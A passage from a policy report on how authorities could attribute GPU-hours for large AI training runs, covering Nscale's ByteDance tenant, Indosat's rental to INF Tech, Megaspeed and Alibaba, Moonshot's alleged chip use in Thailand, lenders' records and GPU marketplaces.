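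Revenue is a poor guide to the number of GPU-hours used. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, $24 million would pay for 8 million GPU-hours, or the whole cluster for about 145 days. That is plausible for chips bought with a loan signed in June. At $2, it would pay for 12 million hours, and the cluster would have had to start work in late May, before the loan was signed. The $3 estimate implies at most about 2.3×10^25 operations in 2025, enough for a run above the European threshold. But the price is not public, and some of the $24 million may have come from the earlier project. Spring had also committed to renting the chips, so it may have paid for hours when they were idle. Nscale's logs would resolve most of this uncertainty.

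They might not show what the work was. Nothing public shows which models, if any, ByteDance trained at Glomfjord. Seglsten notes that the B200 is typically used both to train and to run models, and Arroyo and Ford wrote that companies such as ByteDance would rent the chips in Nscale's planned data centres for both purposes. Spring's two known products, Trae and Dola, need a lot of computing to answer users' requests, so the cluster quite possibly did no large training run.

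The anomaly reports would be of little help. Tom's Hardware does not report how the parties defined an anomaly, but the terms concerned breaches of export controls. Training a large model is a normal use of 2,304 linked GPUs and, for a tenant renting lawfully, no obvious sign of a breach. An absence of anomaly reports would therefore be consistent with either a year of training or a year of answering questions from Dola's users. For a cross-check, Macquarie would have had to ask for regular totals of GPU-hours.

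The site's electricity use might give a better clue. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so Spring's 288 servers would need about 4 megawatts at full load. Only 6.4 of the planned 30 megawatts at Glomfjord were running by October 2026, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода*. If little else was running there in 2025, the site's total use would roughly follow Spring's activity. In a large data centre with dozens of tenants, total use would not reveal any one tenant's activity.

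After the disclosure, Nscale said that its new contracts would bring Spring's share of revenue below 20%, and that it would keep falling. By then Nscale had signed deals worth about $44 billion with Microsoft and $45 billion with Anthropic. Dina cites a finding by Fortune that one customer provided 52% of Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026. If Spring's share had already dropped by then, this was a different customer, but the prospectus doesn't name it. In December, Hindustan Times relayed another Financial Times report that Nscale had agreements with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, for at least 30 megawatts of capacity, worth around $3 billion.

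### Other lenders with customer records

Lenders other than Macquarie also have a reason to look at a neocloud's customers. In 2025 Nscale sought loans backed by its chips, data-centre leases and customer contracts, according to Arroyo and Ford. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* reported that a later loan of $1.4 billion, from Pimco, Blue Owl, LuminArx and others, pays for GPUs linked to contracts that customers had already signed. The law firm Milbank (2026), which advised Nscale, listed clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. One group of lenders thus has an interest in contracts in four countries, while a national regulator might see only the site on its own territory.

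Some lenders also finance competing providers. Macquarie's *Accelerating investment in compute infrastructure for Fluidstack* describes a loan to another AI cloud company, secured on its GPUs. If both borrowers had to report on their customers, Macquarie might notice that two tenants belonged to one group, which neither borrower could see alone. It is not public whether Macquarie set similar conditions for Fluidstack. It may not have, since it set Nscale's conditions because Spring's parent was Chinese. The Financial Times' *Data centre deals attract billions despite geopolitical tensions* reports that some investors are wary of tenants such as ByteDance. An American AI lab would probably worry a lender less, although its training runs could be much larger.

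A lender can usually see who its borrower's direct customer is, but not whether that customer resells the compute. If CoreWeave's lenders examined the capacity that Google rents, they would find a contract with Google. Because Google's credit is excellent, they would have no financial reason to ask whether it was selling the compute to OpenAI. When a company pays for a cluster with its own money, there is no lender to ask. Even at Glomfjord, Macquarie would normally lose its right to the reports once Nscale had repaid the loan, while Spring could keep renting the chips.

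## Southeast Asian cloud operators and Chinese AI developers

The reporters who found ByteDance behind the chips at Glomfjord had a loan agreement that named the tenant. Outsiders trying to connect Chinese AI developers with chips in Southeast Asia have started from other points. In Indonesia, journalists followed a shipment of servers to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. In Singapore and Malaysia, US officials and reporters have examined a cloud company called Megaspeed for more than a year, and its ownership, stock of chips and customers are still in dispute. In Thailand, a White House official began with the developer, Moonshot AI of Beijing, and accused it of using restricted chips there.

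Most of these investigators were not looking into rentals themselves, because US rules still allowed rentals outside China until November 2026, according to Thairath Online. US agencies mainly asked where the hardware had gone. There is much less public evidence about who used it and for how many hours.

### INF Tech and Indosat

The Wall Street Journal traced 32 Nvidia GB200 server racks, each holding 72 Blackwell chips (2,304 in all), from Nvidia to INF Tech. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, the Silicon Valley server maker Aivres bought the chips from Nvidia and sold the racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health, rents them from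 Indosat. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* dates the sale to mid-2024 and reports that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer. All three outlets rely on the Journal, so they don't independently confirm its account.

Aivres both sold the hardware and brokered the lease, so its files, unlike most server makers', should list the tenant as well as the buyer. The other companies' roles in the deal suggest what their files contain.

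| Company | Part in the deal | What it would normally have on file | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sold the chips to Aivres | The sale, chip type and serial numbers, perhaps the intended buyer | The lease and the hours |
| Aivres | Built and sold the racks, found the tenant | Indosat's order, shipping papers, rack serial numbers, correspondence with INF Tech | The hours, unless it also services the racks |
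| Indosat | Owns the racks and rents them out | The purchase, the lease, invoices, server assignments, power and network readings | INF Tech's code and data |
| Owner of the building, if not Indosat | Houses the racks | Its lease with Indosat and the power draw | INF Tech's name |
| INF Tech | Tenant and probable trainer | The lease, invoices, code and training logs | The chips' earlier history |

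If Aivres earned a commission for the introduction, it would also have a payment record linking the sale to the lease. Even without that record, these files should be fairly easy to match, because Indosat bought specific racks for a specific tenant. Its purchase order, the serial numbers and the lease should all refer to the same 2,304 chips.

That is also the number of chips that Spring rented in Norway, and a GB200 chip, at about 2.5×10^15 operations a second, is only slightly faster than Spring's B200s. INF Tech would therefore also need about two months to pass the European threshold, and about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations. A regulator in California could therefore stop worrying about this cluster quite quickly, unless INF Tech was also renting others, and Indosat would have no way of knowing whether it was.

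The Journal's investigation identifies the tenant, but it is harder to establish how many hours INF Tech used the cluster and for what work. If Indosat charges a fixed rent for the whole cluster, an authority would need its server logs or power readings to tell busy hours from idle ones. INF Tech may also spend much of its time on the cluster running finished models for clients in finance and health. It is still the most likely trainer of any model produced there, because it is an AI developer and, unlike Spring, is not part of a large corporate group whose research teams might be the real users.

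Tom's Hardware treats INF Tech's access as legal. The company was not on the Entity List, the US government's list of organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require licences for such rentals, according to Asia Times, and BIS then imposed its own rule in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarizes that rule. The earlier legality probably helped the reporters, because companies that think they have broken no law have less reason to hide their contracts.

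### The owners of Aivres and RiCloud

Aivres, a Californian company, is also a link in the Megaspeed case. It was called Inspur Systems but changed its name after the US government put the Chinese server company Inspur on the Entity List in 2023, claiming that Inspur had worked on military supercomputers. CBS News worked with C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that uses public records to uncover smuggling, and concluded in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* that Chinese-owned companies control both Aivres and a newer firm called RiCloud AI.

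Sources describe Aivres's parent slightly differently. PC Gamer, citing the Journal, says Inspur owns a third of the parent. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* cites court filings that describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, a Chinese company in the wider Inspur group. Both accounts can be true if IEIT is the parent in which Inspur owns a third. Even then, the ultimate parent would be IEIT under a rule based on majority ownership, but might be Inspur under one based on practical control.

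A supplier that screened only its customer's name would have missed this, because Aivres itself is not on the Entity List. Matching by name would also fail to link older records of Inspur Systems to newer ones of Aivres. A registration number normally stays the same when a company changes its name, which is another reason to prefer it for cross-checks.

Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records cited by CBS. Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs* reports that about $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, which went to two cloud companies in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani. IBTimes UK says the two companies supply cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance, and adds that the records don't establish that anyone transferred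 restricted chips to China illegally. The trade records cover only shipments, so the Chinese customers' names must come from other sources.

RiCloud, based in San Jose, is at an earlier stage. Its owner is Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation, and Nvidia counts sales to it as American in its filings. CBS found a plan this year for RiCloud to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, for $120 million, to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. According to UKNIP's *Nvidia chip sales to Chinese-owned firms under scrutiny*, a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the plan as a non-binding letter of intent, with a deposit that might be refundable.

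At the usual eight chips per server, the lease would cover 2,400 GPUs, about as many as INF Tech rents. If the deal goes ahead, the importer would be RiCloud's tenant of record. It might be moving into AI itself, but it would more likely sublet the chips, and then RiCloud's customer file would contain little about who trained a model on them. Nobody has shown that these servers have been used, and the US government has accused neither RiCloud nor Yuxing of wrongdoing.

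How much revenue Nvidia attributes to China depends heavily on how it assigns customers to countries. In November 2025, IBTimes UK reports, Nvidia stopped reporting revenue by customers' billing addresses and began using the location of their headquarters. The change reassigned $7.9 billion of 2024 billings to customers headquartered in China. The new method still seems to place RiCloud in the United States, because its headquarters are in San Jose, even though its parent is in Shenzhen. Nvidia warns that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all be in different places.

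### Megaspeed's owners, chips and customers

Megaspeed is a neocloud registered in Singapore, with data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that it had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Re-exporting the chips would have broken US law, while renting them out from Malaysia was permitted at the time. For a cross-check, Megaspeed should have logs of Chinese customers' hours if they used the chips remotely. If the chips went to China, the company running them there would have the logs, and Megaspeed would at most have a record of the sale.

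Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with US export controls. Nvidia has repeatedly said that it found no evidence of diversion.

Megaspeed's ownership is unclear even in sources hostile to it. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, Eastland and Diaz describe the company as a former spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese gaming enterprise. Cotton (2025), the Republican senator who asked the Commerce Department to investigate, called 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. The Commerce Department has since listed "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The alias suggests a continuing connection to 7Road but doesn't prove who owns Megaspeed's shares.

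CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* names another Singapore company, Swiftdata, as Megaspeed's owner and describes a former executive as Megaspeed's controlling shareholder. Both can be true if she controls Swiftdata. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, but she could have kept her shares.

Eastland and Diaz report that the US government has been investigating Megaspeed's ownership as well as the alleged smuggling. Ownership matters because a sale of advanced chips to a Singaporean company needed no US licence at the time, whereas a sale to a company with a Chinese parent probably did. It also affects how much an authority could trust Megaspeed's records. If a Chinese developer or its affiliates controlled Megaspeed, its logs would be no more independent than a developer's logs of its own data centre.

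Estimates of the value of Megaspeed's chips vary more than twofold. The Times's figure is $2 billion, while NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites about $4.6 billion, from Bloomberg's review of trade records. The two may cover different periods or suppliers. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip, including its share of the rack. At that price, $2 billion would buy about 46,000 GB200 chips and $4.6 billion about 106,000. Running together at 35% of peak, 46,000 chips would complete 10^26 operations in about a month, and 106,000 in less than two weeks. These figures are rough because Megaspeed certainly bought a mixture of chips at various prices, but either estimate would make it large enough to matter under any of the current thresholds.

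Comparing Megaspeed's chip imports with their use would be a good test of whether the chips are where the company says they are. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a second-hand account, claims there is a large gap between the two. It also reports that a 2024 Megaspeed investor presentation gave the location of its largest cluster only as "a specific area". The gap is equally consistent with smuggling, servers awaiting installation, or customers missing from the usage data. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that it had no clear evidence of violations.

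Megaspeed's best-documented customer is Alibaba, which rents through its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. A person familiar with the deal told reporters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia and had taken some of their assets as security. According to CNA, the Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged its entire business to Apex. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024. Company filings confirm that Apex has a security interest in Speedmatrix but don't include the amount.

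This reverses the arrangement at Glomfjord, where a bank provided the money and made Nscale monitor the tenant. At Megaspeed, the tenant provided at least part of the money. Apex had good reason to keep track of the machines that secured its payment, so it may have a better inventory than most customers. But it had no reason to report on Alibaba's use of them, and the reports mention no outside lender that could have asked about it.

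The prepayment is a poor measure of the compute Alibaba has used so far. At $3 per GPU-hour, the price assumed earlier for Spring, $4.2 billion would buy 1.4 billion GPU-hours, about 17 times the 80 million H100-hours in the example of a run just over 10^26 operations. The money presumably covers several years, and some of it went to other companies. An authority that converted it all into hours for the year of payment would count a huge amount of compute that Alibaba had not yet received.

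Nvidia may also have known about Alibaba. According to the Financial Times, Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. If so, Nvidia learned the name of an important end customer during its approval process, although later shipping records would not show it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked in November 2026 whether Nvidia had known its client or had been selling to "pass-through shell companies". Nvidia says it recently formed a committee to oversee compliance with export controls.

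None of this establishes that Alibaba trained a model on Megaspeed's chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, a category that includes many sites besides Megaspeed's. Alibaba's denial doesn't settle the question either. The company says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, which could also be true of a company that rented them in Malaysia and trained models there.

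### What the US government has found

Press accounts disagree about whether the US has blacklisted Megaspeed, mainly because they were written at different times. Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add it to the Entity List until November 23, 2026. Reports between those dates that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List were therefore correct.

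The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline, which the Commerce and Justice departments published a week before the listing. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Neither department announced charges against the company.

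Commerce's request to Nvidia resembles a traceback duty for hardware, since it covered Nvidia's own sales and those through intermediaries such as server makers. It could help establish how many chips Megaspeed had bought, but it would not show how many hours Alibaba or anyone else had used, because Nvidia had no part in the rentals.

The listing names Megaspeed International, Swiftdata, Apex, Speedmatrix and three other companies. BIS cited "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. This is not a finding that diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny points out, and The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* notes that the document does not specify the products or their intended recipients. Suppliers now need a licence to send any of the seven companies anything covered by US export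 rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. Alibaba says Apex's inclusion is an error and that it will challenge the decision.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop chip sales at all. BIS had left out a footnote that normally extends such listings to foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan. BIS rejected his reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* supports BIS's position on advanced processors, because a separate rule already covers them wherever they are made. Companies will probably treat the chips as covered unless a court tells them otherwise.

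The more important limit for attribution is that the Entity List restricts what a company can receive but does not require Megaspeed to disclose who rents the chips it already has. The listing may also complicate Apex's security over Speedmatrix's servers. Because the rule covers transfers within a country, Apex would presumably need a licence to take over the servers if Megaspeed failed to deliver, and that requirement would leave the chips with an owner the customer no longer trusts.

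NextShark reports that Malaysia's trade ministry will go further and tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. Building owners will therefore need to know which of their tenants belong to the group, and the official list is an unreliable guide. BIS placed three of the companies in Malaysia, but the ministry said that only two, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are Malaysian. The third, PT Megaspeed International, may be an Indonesian company with a Malaysian address, since "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian limited company. A building owner searching for it in the Malaysian company register could easily find nothing.

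Cherney reported for Reuters in October 2025 that Singapore's police were conducting their own investigation into suspected breaches of domestic law, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the listing that it would continue. Singapore's government has also complained of "limited" help from the US despite repeated requests. Megaspeed's group has companies in at least three countries, and each national authority can demand only some of their files.

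### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of having "acquired" servers with GB300 chips and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", as quoted in The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. The GB300 is a later version of the Blackwell system that INF Tech rents.

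Kratsios did not name a model in the quoted sentence, but several reports do. *U.S. Accuses Moonshot AI of Using Restricted NVIDIA Chips, Stealing IP* reports that he said Moonshot used the chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3, the model it had released the week before. Quartz (2026) also connects the restricted chips with K3. The inference is understandable given the timing and Kratsios's separate accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it trained on that model's output. But his words about the chips support the weaker claim that Moonshot had access to GB300s in Thailand and probably trained models of some kind on them. He stated the access as fact and hedged only the claim about training.

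"Acquired" and "accessed" also describe different arrangements. If Moonshot bought the servers, it owned the chips and trained the model, and the purchase would probably have needed a US licence. If it rented time on someone else's servers, a company in Thailand should have a contract and a billing record, and US rules may have permitted this. Kratsios seems to allege both without saying whether the servers Moonshot acquired were the ones in Thailand.

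Kratsios's quoted words identify no operator, site, date or number of chips. The White House may have had intelligence that it did not want to publish, but then outsiders have only its word for the claim. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* offers partial support. It relays a report in which three unnamed people said that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. They support the claim about the type of chip and, unlike Kratsios, name the model. For the location, the summary cites Kratsios. The claim that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand therefore combines two sources, neither of which clearly supports all of it. A detailed reply from Moonshot would help, but it would still be the trainer's own account.

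K3's published size also isn't enough to tell how much compute to look for. OODA Loop reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters used for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces. If Moonshot trained K3 on 15 trillion pieces and used every parameter for each one, the run would take about 2.5×10^26 operations, or about 37,000 GB300s for 90 days at 35% of peak. Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. If K3 used 100 billion, the run would take about 9×10^24 operations, or about 1,300 chips for the same period. The first run would exceed every threshold, while the second would fall just below the European one.

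The US government has at least formally followed up the accusation. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reported in July that BIS was investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. An administration official said talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were preliminary. Moonshot was not among the seven companies that BIS added in November, its first additions since October 2025.

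One of those seven is Megaspeed (Thailand), but that does not show that Megaspeed supplied Moonshot. Neither Kratsios's quoted words nor BIS's stated reasons connect the two companies.

### Where an authority could start

An authority that wanted GPU-hours from these cases would need to approach different companies in each.

| Case | What outsiders know best | Who established it | What is still missing | First records to request |
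|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | The tenant and the number of chips | Journalists tracing a sale | Hours, and whether the work was training | Indosat's lease and server logs |
| Megaspeed | The operator and one large customer | Journalists, company filings, a US investigation | Ultimate owner, number and location of chips, other customers | Serial numbers from Nvidia and Aivres, then customer contracts across the group |
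| Moonshot | The developer | A White House official, with unnamed sources on the chips | The operator, the site, the hours | Shipping records for GB300s in Thailand, then operators' customer lists |

When the tenant is known, checking its compute use is mostly accounting. Indonesian authorities could ask Indosat how many GPU hours INF Tech used, and whoever received INF Tech's report could compare the two figures. INF Tech would also have to name its other suppliers, since Indosat can confirm only the use of its own servers.

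At Megaspeed, the authority would need an inventory of the machines before it could rely on the recorded hours of use. Serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers would show which machines Megaspeed should have, and inspectors could check them against the machines in its data centres. If 10,000 chips were missing, accurate logs from the rest could still omit most of a customer's usage. It would make sense to add up the contracts of every company in the group, and to ask Apex which Alibaba team had used the capacity, only after the inventory was complete.

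In the Moonshot case, there is no known operator to ask. An authority could search Thai cloud companies' customer lists for Moonshot's name, but finding nothing would prove very little, because Moonshot might have rented through a reseller or, as ByteDance did in Norway, through a subsidiary. Starting from the hardware would be slower but more reliable. Nvidia and the server makers know where they shipped GB300 systems, and a large cluster of them is hard to hide from a power company. The authority could then ask each operator it identified to account for its heavy users during the months before K3's release. This would require Thai cooperation, since the operators' files are in Thailand, and American cooperation, since the best shipping records are in California.

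## GPU marketplaces and training split across accounts

Nscale, Indosat and Megaspeed rented large clusters to a few tenants, while GPU marketplaces serve thousands of smaller renters. A regulator might worry that a developer could split a large training run across many small rentals under different names. How realistic that is depends on what the platforms know about their customers and how well training works on scattered machines.

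### How a marketplace rental works

Vast.ai, a marketplace based in Los Angeles, lists machines that belong to other people. An owner, called a host, registers a machine, installs Vast.ai's software on it and sets a price. According to *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, Vast.ai's page for prospective hosts, owners range from people with a single workstation to professional data centres, and the platform has more than 120,000 users looking for GPUs. Renters search the offers by GPU model, price, location and reliability. When a renter picks one, Vast.ai opens a container, an isolated environment for the renter's software, on the host's machine. Renters pay in advance, and Vast.ai deducts the cost every few seconds. Those who can tolerate interruptions may bid for a lower price, but they lose the machine when someone outbids them.

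Vast.ai finds the customers, bills them and supports them, but the rental contract is between the host and the renter. Runpod has a similar arrangement on its Community Cloud, which offers other people's machines. ConductAtlas' *Community Cloud No-Warranty and No-Support Disclaimer*, a summary of Runpod's terms, reports that Runpod is not a party to the transactions between hosts and users there. A rule that requires whoever signs with the trainer to name it could therefore put the duty on someone with a gaming PC who has never learned the renter's name. The rule would need to cover the platform that opens the account and collects the money.

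SF Compute works more like a commodities exchange. Buyers and sellers post orders for a set number of nodes (servers, typically with eight GPUs each) in a set region and period, and the company matches the orders. It has also begun building its own data centres, so it is partly a neocloud. Prime Intellect, which also trains models, gathers offers from other cloud companies on one platform. Its suppliers include Nebius, according to Nebius' *Prime Intellect*.

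### What hosts and renters have to reveal

Platforms check hosts more thoroughly than renters, probably because they pay hosts and put customers' data on hosts' machines. Checking renters more thoroughly than hosts would be more useful for identifying who trained a model.

| Platform | Checks on hosts or suppliers | What renters provide | Payment | Records useful for a cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
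| Vast.ai | Identity verification and a signed hosting agreement | A verified email address, plus name, address and phone number if given | Card or cryptocurrency, from $5 | Rentals, internet addresses, history of changes to account details |
| Runpod | Identity checks on all hosts, under an earlier version of its documentation | Contact details, possibly a company name, and a declaration about sanctions | Card or bank account | Order history, internet addresses |
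| SF Compute | Technical vetting of clusters | An application for each user, and a declaration about sanctions, owners and control | Prepayment or card | Orders with size, dates and region |

The renters' column describes what the companies may collect, which can be more than they require. Under Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may collect names, postal addresses and payment details, but users can withhold personal information if they are willing to forgo some features. Users have to verify an email address before renting. In Runpod's *Privacy Policy* (2025), users agree not to supply government identification numbers, which suggests that a passport or tax number isn't part of the usual sign-up. Runpod required hosts to undergo know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks.

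Much of the remaining information comes from renters' own declarations. Runpod's customers declare that they are not on US sanctions lists or under the control of anyone in an embargoed country, according to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*. Under SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025), customers also declare that no one on the Entity List owns them, controls them or is using them as an agent. That covers ultimate parents and hidden principals, but SF Compute disclaims any warranty about who its customers are. The TensorDock marketplace's terms of service go furthest, because buyers declare that they are buying for themselves and not for resale or use by another entity. If every buyer told the truth, the tenant of record would be the trainer, or at least part of the same company.

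A marketplace may be a more cooperative source of information than a neocloud. CoreWeave may disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's consent only if legally compelled, whereas Vast.ai reserves the right to disclose personal information if a government agency asks for its cooperation. Vast.ai also compares users' details to find people with several accounts or aliases, and keeps a history of changed information to investigate fraud. This is presumably meant to stop people from abusing discounts or using stolen cards, but the same comparison could link accounts that one developer had opened.

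How long marketplaces keep this information is less certain. Runpod sets no fixed retention period. Vast.ai keeps some personal information after an account closes. Under Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement*, customers can require it to delete personal data it handled on their behalf, unless the law requires it to keep the data. Billing records probably fall outside that agreement, but a reporting law could remove the doubt by setting a retention period.

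### Who can name the renter

The host knows which of its machines were in use and when, and can measure their power draw. It may also see internet addresses, and a host with full control of a machine can often look inside a container. TensorDock's *Supplier Hosting Agreement* forbids hosts from accessing or disclosing customers' data, so an authority should not expect a host to volunteer information about what its renters were doing.

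The platform has records of the account, the machines and the hours, and payment companies have records of the payments. Vast.ai never sees card numbers, which go directly to the payment processor Stripe, and its cryptocurrency payments go through BitPay and Crypto.com. Any of these companies may have a more accurate name for the payer than Vast.ai does, although the payer could be a colleague or an accountant rather than the person who trained the model.

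An upstream cloud knows the least about who is using its GPUs. When a customer rents Nebius GPUs through Prime Intellect, Prime Intellect handles the login and the bill, so Nebius's records would normally show Prime Intellect as the tenant. SF Compute's *Supplier Provided* end-customer terms include terms from one of its suppliers, apparently the American cloud company DigitalOcean. The supplier's terms hold a customer responsible for all its "End Users", including intermediaries and the users of other users. They resemble a flow-down duty in that responsibility passes down the chain, but no names come back up, so the supplier can hold a customer accountable for a long chain of users without knowing who they are.

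Renters may know just as little about the companies supplying their compute. In *ClusterMAX 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel criticize Vast.ai for revealing little more than a provider's country. When they rented a machine in Czechia, they had to look up its internet address to guess who ran it. A developer that rented through Vast.ai could honestly report it as the supplier and be unable to name the chip owner. Vast.ai does number its data centres, so the authority would need both the developer and the host to report those numbers.

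Even an accurate order can overstate how much compute a developer used if the developer resold some of it. In *Supercomputers you can sublease*, SF Compute promises tenants that they can sell back GPUs they don't need, though its terms require its authorization first. If a developer bought 100 eight-GPU nodes for 30 days and resold 40% of the GPU time, its original order would show 576,000 GPU-hours, but other people would have used 230,400 of them. The authority would need SF Compute's resale records to subtract those hours from the developer's total and identify who used them.

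### The largest clusters on offer

When Prime Intellect launched its marketplace, it complained that clusters of 16 to 128 or more GPUs were rarely available on demand. The platform has since offered up to 256, according to Sacra's *Prime Compute Meta-Cloud Marketplace*, and SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* mentions large customers who run about 1,000 GPUs with Prime Intellect outside the public marketplace. Vast.ai arranges clusters on request. SF Compute advertises rentals from one node for an hour to thousands of nodes for several years, and its staff handle the larger orders.

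Brokers were already renting out substantial clusters in 2024. Zuhair, in *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese customers were renting GPUs abroad through brokers and paying in cryptocurrency to stay anonymous. Derek Aw, a Bitcoin miner, had persuaded investors to finance H100 clusters and put about 300 servers in a data centre in Brisbane. At eight GPUs per server, that would be 2,400 GPUs, close to the number that Spring and INF Tech later rented.

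The table shows how long these sizes would take to reach the legal thresholds, again assuming H100s running at 35% of peak. Newer chips such as the B200 would take less than half as long.

| Cluster size | Example | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 GPUs | Prime Intellect's marketplace | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| 1,000 GPUs | Prime Intellect's private arrangements | 11 months | 9 years |
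| 2,400 GPUs | Aw's servers in Brisbane | 4½ months | 3.8 years |
| 8,000 GPUs | A 1,000-node order from SF Compute | 6 weeks | 14 months |

Only the larger clusters can reach either threshold in a practical time, and renting one takes more than an email address and a $5 deposit. At $3 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^25 operations on H100s would cost about $24 million. A buyer spending that much negotiates with sales staff, much as it would with a neocloud, and the seller will want to know whether it can pay. Weak checks on ordinary renters would matter for very large models only if a developer could combine hundreds of small rentals into one run.

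### Why training needs fast links

Developers train a large model by dividing the work among many chips. Typically, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes different text and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then exchange these changes, called gradients, and apply the same update so the copies stay identical. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the process as a series of barriers at which every group must wait for the others. If the model is too large for one chip, developers also split each copy among several chips, which must exchange results during every training step.

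The gradients for a model with 72 billion parameters take up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per value. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, a common speed between servers in an AI cluster, can send them once in about three seconds, while a one-gigabit internet connection needs about 19 minutes. At the slower speed, the transfers alone would take more than four months over 10,000 steps, and large runs often have many more steps.

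Most marketplace machines lack high-speed links to each other. SF Compute offers InfiniBand, a fast network, on its bare-metal and managed clusters, which customers have to request. Nanos and colleagues found that Vast.ai's usual containers rule out the standard tools for running a job across several servers. They regard the platform as primarily for individual developers and hobbyists.

Breakdowns are another difficulty. While training its 2024 model Llama 3 405B, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty GPUs or memory. *Agora* explains that operators of central clusters cope by saving progress often, keeping spare servers and restarting automatically. Someone renting from dozens of hosts would have to do the same without controlling the hardware, which the hosts might withdraw.

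### Models trained over the internet

A common way to train over slow connections is to let each site train alone for many steps before the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that trained on a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The run took about 6×10^22 operations by the rule of thumb used earlier for Kimi K3. The European threshold is about 170 times higher, and 10^26 is about 1,700 times higher.

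*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger run, completed by March 2026, that trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers believe the run was the largest yet over globally scattered machines, in both model size and compute. If they used about as much text as INTELLECT-1 did, the run took roughly 4×10^23 operations, about 1/23 of 10^25 and 1/230 of 10^26. The estimate is proportional to the amount of text, and 15 trillion tokens would give 6.5×10^24, still below 10^25. The developers report results competitive with those of centrally trained models, but their comparisons include LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA, which are well behind the best current systems.

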